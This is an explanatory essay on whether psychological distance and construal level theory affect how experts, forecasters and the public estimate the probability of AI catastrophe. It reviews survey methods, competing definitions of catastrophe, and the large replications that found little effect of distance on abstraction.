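# Psychological distance and how experts and the public judge AI catastrophe scenarios

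## What psychological distance is, and how estimates of AI catastrophe are collected

Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. An office worker might be asked how likely it is that a software failure will stop work in her office next week, and how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will have caused human extinction by 2100. For the first question, she can recall the last few outages, she knows which system is fragile, and she will find out in seven days whether she was right. For the second, she has no past cases to count, can picture few of the steps that would lead to extinction, and will probably not live to check her answer. Yet she can answer 5% to either question, and the two written answers will look alike.

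*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers experts' estimates of AI risks as a guide to where decision-makers should spend finite resources. It is therefore important to know how much such estimates depend on how researchers ask the question, rather than on the risk itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Psychological distance is one possible explanation for such differences. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) lists as an open question whether people think about the long-term future in a different frame of mind because it is so remote.

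### The four distances

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the standard account in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). They measure distance from the self in the present place and moment. An event can be distant in four ways, which they summarize, in a phrase quoted in *Climate Change From a Distance*, as when it occurs, where, to whom and whether. A meeting next year is more distant in time than one tomorrow, a flood on another continent is more distant in space than one in the next street, and a stranger unlike oneself is more socially distant than a close friend. The fourth kind of distance is likelihood, which psychologists also call hypotheticality, and it makes improbable or imagined events more distant than probable or real ones.

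An AI catastrophe is usually remote on every dimension of psychological distance, though not always in a straightforward way. Many questions about it have a horizon of 2100, and some give no date at all. A global catastrophe would by definition reach the respondent's own town, but it would probably begin inside computer systems and organisations that most people have never seen, and nobody can point to the place where it would happen. The victims would be humanity in general, including people not yet born, which is socially about as remote as a group can be. The event is also hypothetical, since it has never occurred.

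A researcher can change the date or place in a question and leave the rest alone, but can't do the same with likelihood, because that is what the respondent has to estimate. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is improbable will also feel that it is distant for that reason, and it is hard to tell whether the feeling or the estimate came first.

These distances also shrink as AI advances. A forecaster who in 2026 considers a catastrophe by 2030 is looking only four years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panellists raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. In June 2026, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. Psychological distance is a perception, so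 two people can place the same event at different distances, and the subject may not feel remote at all to someone whose job is training such models.

Trope and Liberman's construal level theory claims that people think of distant things more abstractly and near things more concretely, which would make distance matter more to surveys than if it were only a feeling. Thinking abstractly means representing an event by its purpose and general features instead of its particular details and steps. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

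Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the office worker would picture a technology getting out of hand rather than the sequence of failures that might lead to it. The theory's direct claim is only about abstraction, so it doesn't settle whether this would raise or lower her probability estimate. Calderon and colleagues call such an effect a downstream consequence. It would require distance to make her thinking more abstract and that abstraction to change her estimate, but large replications have mostly failed to find the first of these effects.

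Experimenters either manipulate psychological distance, for instance by telling a random half of participants that an event is near and the other half that it is far, or ask people how close an event feels. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did both. They had some participants co-write stories with an AI system about how a policy risk would affect their own lives, then collected ratings of how close the risk felt. They asked separately which policies people supported. This is sensible because a risk could feel closer to someone who doesn't think it more probable or want anything done about it.

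### Catastrophe and extinction

Forecasters need a definition of extinction that they can check. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity defined it as a human population below 5,000. Existential risk is a broader term, and the review *Extinction of the human species* gives its usual definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A collapse from which humanity never recovered would qualify even if some people survived. The review finds that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition, so researchers set their own thresholds.

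| Who asked | What the event is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species | No date in one version, the next 100 years in another |
| Forecasting Research Institute, "catastrophe" | Within five years, over a tenth of those living when the period began have died | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
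| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 |

The 10% threshold is the nearest thing to a standard, since the organisers of the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel both used it. With a world population of a little over 8 billion, it means more than 800 million deaths within five years. Saeri and colleagues require about one eight-hundredth as many deaths, and an event can meet their financial criterion without killing anyone. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost $120 billion would be catastrophic on their scale, but the Forecasting Research Institute would class it as a major harm event, far below its threshold for a catastrophe.

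Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria within a single level of their scale may not be equally severe. They suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

The definitions also differ in more than severity. The wording that Grace and colleagues used includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, even if nobody dies, but excludes an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity if the survivors recover. Definitions can also differ by cause, and forecasters in the 2026 panel separately estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any source and the chance of one directly caused by AI. Two headline percentages for "AI catastrophe" can therefore differ because they refer to different events, even without any psychological effect.

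### Expert surveys, forecasting panels and opinion polls

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked respondents to answer most questions with a point on a verbal scale, a probability or a year. For extinction, they asked for a single probability.

The researchers asked when technical milestones would arrive, randomly assigning respondents to one of two question formats. In the fixed-years format, people said how likely a milestone was within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, they said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. They also noted that the respondents were experts in AI but not known to be experts in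 forecasting.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a type of expert survey in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that they adopted pragmatic safeguards.

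Forecasting tournaments and panels also include skilled forecasters. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, where most questions resolved within about two years. The 2022 tournament brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two groups explained their probabilities and tried to persuade each other over four months.

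Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers used substitutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and also accurately predicted what other participants would say. They also collected dozens of shorter-run forecasts to learn, over the coming decades, whether people who are right about the near future are also right about the more distant future. The plan is reasonable, but for now readers have a record of accuracy on near events and have to assume that the skill carries over to distant ones.

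The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, puts new questions to a standing group in successive waves. The group has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The wave on major risks ran in May and June 2026 and included members of the public. The organisers asked participants for probabilities and dates.

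They also asked for conditional forecasts, which are estimates that assume a stated scenario happens. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A conditional forecast does not include the forecaster's view of how probable the scenario is, so it is not an overall estimate of the risk.

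Opinion polls survey people with no special knowledge of AI, and pollsters often ask them for something other than a probability. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people about statements describing the next ten years, including that AI "destroys humanity". They rated how much they expected each one, how risky and how beneficial it seemed, and how they felt about it. The results are percentages that can be negative. The average expectancy for the destruction of humanity was minus 19.8%, meaning that people on balance leaned towards not expecting it. This figure is not a probability, and no formula converts it into one.

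Answers about concern are even harder to convert into probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers they surveyed how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and acknowledged that a scenario may worry people because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can therefore consistently call it an extreme concern.

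### Medians, means and standardised differences

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is their sum divided by their number, and a minority of high answers can raise it well above the median. When 1,321 researchers gave Grace and colleagues a probability of extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The standardised difference, written *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 4 points gives a *d* of 0.2, which is conventionally small, and a gap of 16 points gives 0.8, which is conventionally large.

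### Framing effects and biases

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how researchers phrase a question when they intend its content to stay the same. Researchers usually test for one by randomly assigning people to one of two wordings, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. If people give a lower probability of extinction "within the next 100 years" than of extinction at any time, they are correctly answering a narrower question, so this is not a framing effect.

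Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8%, and another group, asked a reworded version of the same question, puts it at 2%. The event cannot have both probabilities on the same evidence, so at least one figure is wrong. We cannot tell which from the comparison, and both may be wrong. The best estimate might be 0.01% or 30%.

Calling one of the answers biased is a stronger claim. A bias is a systematic error in a known direction, and a critic needs a true or agreed benchmark to show one. The office worker's employer could compare her forecasts with the log of outages and find that she expects too many. There is no such record for extinction, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened.

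Probability estimates can be checked against a few rules of logic that everyone accepts. For example, a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be more probable than the same catastrophe by 2100. If a person's answers break this rule, they are inconsistent, but either one could be wrong. Grace and colleagues faced this problem with their fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. They did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. That is a fair compromise, but if both answers are wrong, their average can easily be wrong too.

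Critics of such surveys often suspect bias. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking researchers about extinction in these terms itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He may be right. An experiment with more neutral wording could show whether the phrasing raises the answers, but not that the lower answers were the accurate ones. Dietterich also declined to take part, and rewording would not correct for differences between researchers who reply and those who don't. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted completed the survey. If those who take extinction seriously were more willing to reply, the average would be too high to represent the whole field's opinion.

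## Whether distance makes people think more abstractly

Psychologists have tested construal level theory since the 1990s, mostly with questions about everyday activities such as locking a door or painting a room. The published results looked strong for a long time, but much larger experiments have since found a very small effect for distance in time and no convincing effect for the other three distances.

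### The reasoning behind the theory

People directly experience only their own situation, here and now. To think about next year, another city or someone else's life, they have to form a mental picture, which can be more or less detailed.

Trope and Liberman connect the amount of detail to distance because general features change less than details do from one situation to another. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two requests. "Play a CD" works only in times and places where people have CDs, while "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. Someone planning a party ten years ahead can safely expect music, but not a particular device to play it on. Thinking about distant things in general terms is therefore sensible, because a general description is more likely to turn out to be right.

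Construal level theory also makes a stronger claim, that distance makes people think more abstractly even when they know the details of near and distant events equally well. Ignorance alone could explain why an engineer is vague about the hardware of 2100, since nobody knows what it will be. But the office worker will lock her front door next year in the same way as tomorrow, and the theory still predicts that she will think of next year's locking more as keeping the house safe and less as turning a key. The best-known experiments test this stronger claim.

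Because all four distances share a starting point, Trope and Liberman expect them to have similar effects. They do not specify how large the effects should be, or whether abstraction rises steadily with distance or jumps once something feels far away. This makes the theory difficult to refute, since even a tiny effect in the right direction would fit it.

### The Behavior Identification Form and the first experiments

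Researchers most often measure how abstractly people are thinking with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 activities and offers two descriptions of each, one about how a person does it and one about why. For "locking a door", the options are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". For "taking a test", they are "answering questions" and "showing one's knowledge". The score is the number of times someone picks the "why" description.

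In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of these activities, either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. Calderon and colleagues calculate the standardised difference (*d*) as 0.92, which is conventionally a large effect. In 2006, Fujita and colleagues tested physical distance with 68 students in New York. The students imagined moving to a new apartment, either just under 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles, and then chose descriptions of 13 activities they would do there. The Los Angeles group chose more abstract descriptions, with a *d* of 0.55.

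These effects are sizeable, but the samples were so small that the true values could have been anywhere from very small to very large. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66 in the 1998 experiment and from 0.06 to 1.03 in the 2006 one.

Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 16 people in each group, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.72 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.1, an experiment of that size would nearly always miss it, and any significant result in the right direction would be at least seven times too large. Journals have tended to publish significant results and leave out the others, which is called publication bias, so readers may see mainly the exaggerated ones.

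### Combining the published studies

Researchers later reported similar effects using quite different methods. In 2006, Fujita and colleagues showed New York University students a video and told them it had been filmed either in Manhattan or at the university's campus in Florence. Students who thought it came from Florence used more abstract language. In another experiment that year, Wakslak and colleagues asked people to identify objects from fragments of pictures, which requires seeing the whole rather than the parts. Participants were told that this was practice for a test they might have to take later. Those who thought they had a 5% chance of taking the test did better on the practice items than those who thought they had a 95% chance.

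Soderberg and colleagues averaged the results of 125 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. The average effect of distance on abstraction was 0.475, measured with a version of *d* that adjusts for small samples. They also checked for publication bias with trim-and-fill, a method that estimates which studies are missing and adds them to the average. This added 39 hypothetical studies and lowered the average to 0.299.

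They still concluded that their original estimate was about right. Imprecise measures make effects look smaller than they are, and they argued that this would at least partly offset the exaggeration from publication bias. Laboratories with no ties to Trope or Liberman also reported effects as large (0.482) as those reported by the founders' own students and collaborators (0.469).

The comparison between laboratories makes it unlikely that the founders had a special way of getting results. It is much weaker evidence against publication bias, because independent researchers have just as much trouble publishing experiments that found no effect. There is also no particular reason to expect two biases of unknown size to cancel out.

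Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Publication bias in research on construal level theory* (2024), with a method that averages over several models of how publication bias might work. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than such studies should have produced given their statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size.

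*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method Maier and colleagues used can pull estimates of real effects towards zero twice, first through its starting assumptions about how large effects are and then through the weight it gives to a model in which the effect is exactly zero. If that is right, a result near zero is not enough to show that there is no effect, though the surplus of positive results is harder to dismiss.

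The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack used a different method and reached a similar verdict in *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022). He collected 3,970 test statistics from 200 articles and estimated that only 14% of such tests would be significant if researchers reported all of them. His sample included tests that had nothing to do with the theory, so the figure describes the general quality of these articles better than it describes the effect of distance. More usefully, he predicted that the replication Calderon and colleagues were then planning would find an effect below 0.2, even if the large sample made it statistically significant.

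He had good general reasons to expect a much smaller effect. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications on 15 psychology topics. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did, and three standard corrections for publication bias, including trim-and-fill, did little to reduce the difference. Dividing Soderberg and colleagues' estimate of 0.475 by three gives about 0.16.

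### The multi-lab replication

Calderon and colleagues published the final version of their replication in April 2026. It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people with an average age of 21.6, most of them students.

The team tried to give the theory a fair chance. They screened 106 candidate experiments and excluded any that other researchers had already failed to replicate. They also tested five measures of abstraction by telling people to imagine events in either abstract or concrete terms. Only scores on the Behavior Identification Form shifted as intended, with a large effect (*d* = 1.42). The check mattered because an insensitive measure would show no effect of distance even if one existed.

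The laboratories randomly assigned each participant to a test of one distance, and then to its near or far version. For time and space, the team repeated the 1998 and 2006 experiments as closely as they could. They found no suitable original for the other two distances, so they built new tests on the same pattern. In the likelihood test, participants imagined that they would help a friend move house if the friend got a job. The friend put the chance of getting the job at either 95% or 5%.

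The test of social distance used the participant's own details to invent another person. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who was 26, had a similar education and shared several of her interests, or about Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her. She then chose descriptions of that person's activities.

| Distance | Near and far versions | Original *d* | Replication *d* (95% interval) | Difference in how distant the versions felt (*d*) |
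|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| Space | A new home just outside the participant's city, or outside a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

Only the result for time supports the theory, and it is about one-eleventh the size of the original effect. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The effect was also inconsistent across the questionnaire, with five of the 19 activities showing a clear difference in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction.

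Contrary to the theory, people described those similar to themselves more abstractly, with a social effect of −0.27. A reviewer had anticipated a problem with this comparison. The abstract descriptions on the form tend to be more pleasant than the concrete ones ("showing friendliness" sounds nicer than "saying hello"), and people may want to say nice things about someone like themselves. The team had asked 300 other people to rate the descriptions, and they rated the abstract ones as more positive (*d* = 0.67). After the team adjusted for this, the social effect shrank to 0.006. The original result is therefore no evidence that distance makes people think more concretely, but the adjusted result doesn't support the theory either.

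To check whether the near and far versions felt different enough, the team asked participants to rate how close or distant a situation felt, using the near or far version from a test they had not taken. Ratings of the two versions differed greatly for all four distances, as the last column shows. Laboratories where the two versions felt further apart did not find larger effects on abstraction. The results also did not differ between laboratories by more than chance would produce, so there is no sign that averaging hid a strong effect in some of them.

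If the replication's estimate of the effect of time is about right, most earlier experiments were too small to detect that effect reliably. The median earlier experiment had 70 participants and roughly a 5% chance of finding it. Experiments in the earlier literature typically had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.68, but an experiment would need 4,927 people to have the same chance of detecting the replication's effect of time.

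SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference in Budapest, tested a random sample of 20 published studies of the theory rather than one questionnaire or a few famous experiments. It repeated each study with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10 (a *d* below about 0.2).

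Random selection means nobody can accuse the team of picking weak targets. But the average study had only about 325 participants, too few to detect an effect of 0.08 reliably. The audit is good evidence that the published effects are too large, but it doesn't show that they are all zero, and SIPS leaves open the possibility of small effects.

### Objections to the replication

Defenders of the theory replied in the journal that published the replication. In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, they argue that the project fell short of normal research standards in several ways and that considerable other evidence supports the theory, including recent large preregistered experiments. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a response, but their original report includes checks relevant to most of the objections.

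The defenders complain that many participants were inattentive, which is partly true. About 17% of participants, and 21.5% in the test of time, gave the wrong answer when asked what they had been told to imagine. When Calderon and colleagues removed these people, the effect of time was still 0.08, though the interval now just included zero. Inattention alone could shrink an effect of 0.92 to 0.08 only if more than nine in ten participants had ignored the instruction.

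However, participants could pass the check by remembering the words "next year" without having seriously imagined next year. The median participant finished the session, including questionnaires about mood and thinking style, in under eight minutes. Inattention could plausibly have hidden part of a small effect, but it is very unlikely to have hidden a large one.

They also object that some participants were not native speakers of the language of the study, and that some translations lost the intended meaning. The laboratories used 15 languages and had independent translators turn each translation back into English. If bad translations had hidden a strong effect, it should still have shown up among English speakers, but the team found no evidence that results differed by language or country. The team could not identify people within a laboratory who answered in their second language, because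 the background questions covered nationality but not first language, so that part of the objection stands. However, more than 4,400 of the participants were in mainly English-speaking countries, and it would be surprising if second-language speakers among them hid a large effect.

The commentary also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or confounded with pleasantness. For time and space, this is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings, because the replication took its instructions from the original experiments. If imagining "tomorrow" or "next year" is too weak to change how people think, it is unclear why it had such a large effect on 32 people in 1998. The replication did leave out one task that may have mattered. The 1998 participants first described seven activities in their own words, which might have made them imagine the activities more vividly.

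The criticism is stronger for the social and likelihood tests, which the team had to assemble from parts of other studies. Calderon and colleagues agree that pleasantness distorted the social result. But accounting for pleasantness doesn't produce the predicted effect, except perhaps for time. When the two descriptions of an activity are equally pleasant, the estimated effect of time rises from 0.08 to 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.19). This is the replication's most favourable result for the theory, but it is only about an eighth of the effect reported in 1998.

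The defenders are also right that the ratings of distance did not check the actual manipulations, in the sense that the people who rated a situation had not taken the test it came from. The team used separate raters so that participants' earlier answers and memories would not affect the ratings. The ratings show that next year feels more distant than tomorrow to people like the participants, but not that those who took the test about time kept next year in mind while they chose between descriptions.

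The defenders also reanalysed some of the replication's data and ran a new experiment, and they report an effect of temporal distance in both. Calderon and colleagues found a small effect of time too, so the dispute is about how large the effect is and how much it matters. Evidence about time can't establish the predictions about space, social distance and likelihood, although Trope and Liberman expected all four to work in similar ways.

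A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about design and measurement, but focuses less on whether the theory passed or failed than on how psychologists should revise theories as evidence accumulates. The concern about measurement is justified, because the Behavior Identification Form measures only whether people think about why or how they do something, whereas the theory also covers, for example, whether they group things into broad or narrow categories. Calderon and colleagues accept this limitation and mention research suggesting that a modified form may detect larger and more reliable effects of time. Distance might therefore affect some kind of abstraction that the form misses. But this would be a different finding from the one that made the theory famous, and researchers would need samples large enough to avoid the original problem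 to establish it.

### The remaining evidence for distance in time

The best positive result comes from Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021). They tested 520 students at the University of California, Davis, of whom 485 remained after exclusions, and had decided in advance how to analyse the results and whom to exclude. They also worked harder than most to get participants to imagine the right time. Students had to select the date one day or one year ahead, then spend a full minute imagining their lives on that date. Those who imagined a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined the next day (*d* = 0.276, interval 0.097 to 0.455).

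It is a careful experiment, and Sánchez and colleagues are cautious about it. They write that the 2015 meta-analysis, which Ledgerwood had also worked on, probably overestimated the effect, and they mention inconsistent results in their own pilot studies. They also list earlier experiments with the Behavior Identification Form. By far the largest, an unpublished one by Bar-Anan in 2009 with 897 participants, found an effect in the opposite direction, with people choosing fewer abstract descriptions for the more distant future (−0.18).

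The two large preregistered results for time could reflect the same true effect, because their intervals overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16. That range includes the estimate of 0.12 that accounts for pleasantness. Alternatively, the minute of imagining may have made the true effect larger in the California study. That would be worth testing, but it would also mean that the effect depends on people deliberately imagining a date, which few respondents to an AI survey are likely to do.

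These experiments may understate the effect of distance on judgments of AI catastrophe in one respect. They compare tomorrow with next year, whereas a forecaster may have to compare next year with 2100. Soderberg and colleagues found that effects tended to be larger when the gap between the near and far dates was wider. However, they tested this only for gaps of a year or less and relied on a literature that we now have good reason to distrust, so we can infer little from it about a gap of 75 years. The experiments also used activities such as locking a door, which most people have done many times and can easily recall in detail, whereas nobody has details of an AI catastrophe to recall. Answers about such a catastrophe may well be abstract, but mainly because people know so little about how it would happen, which would be true even if the question were about next year.

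Calderon and colleagues ask how such small effects on abstraction could account for the much larger effects of distance on judgement and behaviour reported in the literature. Suppose that moving an event from tomorrow to next year makes people's thinking more abstract by 0.12 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of extra abstraction shifts their probability estimates by a whole standard deviation, which would be an extraordinarily strong influence. Distance would still shift the estimates by only 0.12 standard deviations through abstraction. If distance has a much larger effect than that on how people judge a risk, most of the effect must come about in some other way.

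## Whether a risk that feels closer seems likelier or more worrying

When researchers make a risk feel closer, they may be trying to change how probable people think it is, how much it worries them, or what they want done about it. One of these can be high while another is low. A homeowner may think a house fire is very unlikely and rarely worry about one, but still buy insurance. An airline passenger may know that the flight is safe and still be afraid. Only judged probability bears directly on a survey that asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but much of the research on distance measures concern or support for action instead.

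Distance can also change how much people care about an outcome when its probability is fixed. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, asked 5,095 Americans to choose between saving fewer lives now and more lives in the future. As the future rescue became less certain, people increasingly preferred to save the fewer lives now, especially when the future lives belonged to a more distant generation. Researchers state the odds in such tasks, so the extra preference for the present reflects how much people value distant lives rather than how likely they think the rescue is.

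### Abstract thinking and judged probability

*The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* (Wakslak and Trope, 2009) makes the most direct claim about probability. It reports that people led to think abstractly judged events less likely than people led to think concretely, even when the task that set their way of thinking had nothing to do with those events. The events were ordinary. *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks* (Lermer, Streicher and colleagues, 2016) quotes a question about how likely a man called Jack is to find a credit-card offer in his mail.

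Wakslak and Trope reason that people usually know few details about improbable events and so think of them in general terms. People therefore come to associate abstraction with improbability, and someone who happens to be thinking abstractly takes this as a sign that an event is unlikely.

The link between likelihood and abstraction is now in doubt. Calderon and colleagues found almost no difference in how abstractly people thought about an event with a 95% chance and one with a 5% chance. Vrablicz did not find a link either in her master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *What are the Odds?* (2021). She points out that only eight of the 310 effects in Soderberg and colleagues' meta-analysis involved likelihood, and seven came from a single paper. Abstract thinking might still lower probability estimates for some other reason. Lermer and colleagues suggest that it weakens people's emotional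 reaction to a risk, which would make the risk seem smaller.

The first experiment tested the effect on real dangers. In it, 93 students and alumni of a Bavarian university did one of two word tasks or no task. For each of 30 words, the abstract group named a broader category (such as "plant" for "flower") and the concrete group named an example (such as "rose"). Everyone then estimated the chance that a person in Germany would die within a year from each of 12 causes, on a scale from 1 in 1 to 1 in 100 million. The abstract group's estimates were lower on average than the concrete group's, and the difference was statistically significant for half of the causes.

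The effect was weaker in the second experiment, where 115 people estimated their own risk of dying. It disappeared in the third, with 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company. The abstract and concrete groups gave similar estimates, and both were mostly higher than those of managers who had done no word task. Lermer and colleagues suggest that the abstract task failed, perhaps because it puzzled the managers and made them think about details. But they inferred this from the estimates, which would look the same if abstraction had no effect on managers.

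The first experiment had about 31 people per group, so a difference had to reach roughly half a standard deviation to count as significant. As with the early experiments on abstraction, a significant result from groups this small probably overstates the true effect. The 78-laboratory replication doesn't resolve this, because it measured abstraction but not probability estimates. There is only thin evidence that abstract thinking lowers ordinary people's estimates, and the only professionals in these experiments did not show the effect.

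### "Every day" and "every year"

In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) varied only how near a risk sounded. Students read that a health hazard affected people either "every day" or "every year", then estimated their own risk from 0 to 100.

| Hazard | Students in the experiment | Own risk, "every day" | Own risk, "every year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | 46 | 22.0 | 4.9 |
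| Mobile phone radiation | 64 | 67.9 | 25.6 |
| Heart disease | 153, in eight groups | 55.5 | 41.6 |

These differences are very large for a one-word change. Chandran and Menon use construal level theory to argue that "every day" makes the hazard seem near and concrete, and so more threatening. In the heart disease experiment, students did rate the "day" messages as nearer in time and easier to picture.

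However, the messages said only that a significant number of people were affected. A reader who takes that to mean 1,000 people would be right to think the daily version describes a much greater risk, since 1,000 every day is 365,000 a year. The two wordings would then differ in content, so the result would not be a framing effect. The same reading explains why the effect reversed when the message described people who avoided heart disease, since the risk is lower if more people avoid it.

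Some of the results fit this explanation less well. In the mononucleosis experiment, the daily wording greatly raised students' estimates for themselves but barely changed their estimates for the average undergraduate (25.9 against 21.3). A higher rate of infection should have raised both. Some of the heart disease groups also read about "tomorrow" or "a year from now". Those phrases don't obviously imply different rates, but "tomorrow" still produced higher estimates (48.0 against 36.7). These comparisons rest on about 19 to 23 students per group, so they are suggestive at best.

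Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, removed the ambiguity by stating the number of deaths. They had 48 Australian students rate the risk of 11 causes of death twice, a week apart, on a scale from 0 to 25. One questionnaire gave deaths per day and the other gave roughly equivalent deaths per year, such as 100 cancer deaths every day or 36,500 every year. The yearly version now seemed riskier for all 11 causes, with an average rating of 14.5 compared with 13.2 for the daily version. Bonner and Newell conclude that people respond to the size of the number and adjust too little for the period it covers. Nearness may still have had some effect, but if so, the larger number outweighed it.

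Huang and Xu's meta-analysis, *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention* (2024), gives a more general estimate by combining experiments that compared messages about near and distant consequences. Messages about near consequences raised perceived risk slightly, with a correlation of 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2. That figure comes from 14 effects and 977 people in total, and because the experiments were small, the true effect may well be smaller. "Perceived risk" is also a looser measure than probability, since someone who rates a danger as high may be thinking of how bad it would be.

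### Hanson's near and far argument

The economist Robin Hanson draws much broader conclusions from construal level theory. In *Near-Far Summary*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the aspects of nearness tend to bring one another to mind, as do the aspects of distance. His "near" list, reproduced on the LessWrong page *Near far thinking*, includes here, now, us, concrete detail, and safe, feasible acts. His "far" list includes other places, times and people, unlikely global events, symbolic concerns and confident predictions.

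An AI catastrophe decades away would belong almost entirely on the "far" list. If Hanson is right, people will judge it by their ideals and by simple theories or trends, and overlook complicating details. In *Far is Overconfident*, he adds that the world is usually more complicated than our mental models, so neglecting detail makes us overconfident.

Much of this depends on the contested experiments. Hanson presents his near and far effects as construal level theory under another name, and relies on Trope and Liberman's review for the claim that the different distances are partly interchangeable. That claim fared worst in the large replication. His view that people are more idealistic about distant things comes from the same body of research. The replication did not test idealism, but nearly every study in the SIPS audit failed to replicate, so the theory's other findings may also be unreliable.

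The claim about simple theories has some experimental support. *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (2006), which Liberman and Trope co-wrote, reports that people were more confident in using a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments when they thought the experiments would take place later. When people predicted their own scores on a distant test, they relied on how well they knew the subject and disregarded whether the questions would be multiple choice. That looks like a mistake, because the format matters as much next year as it does tomorrow. But these findings again concern distance in time, and they date from a period when small samples were normal.

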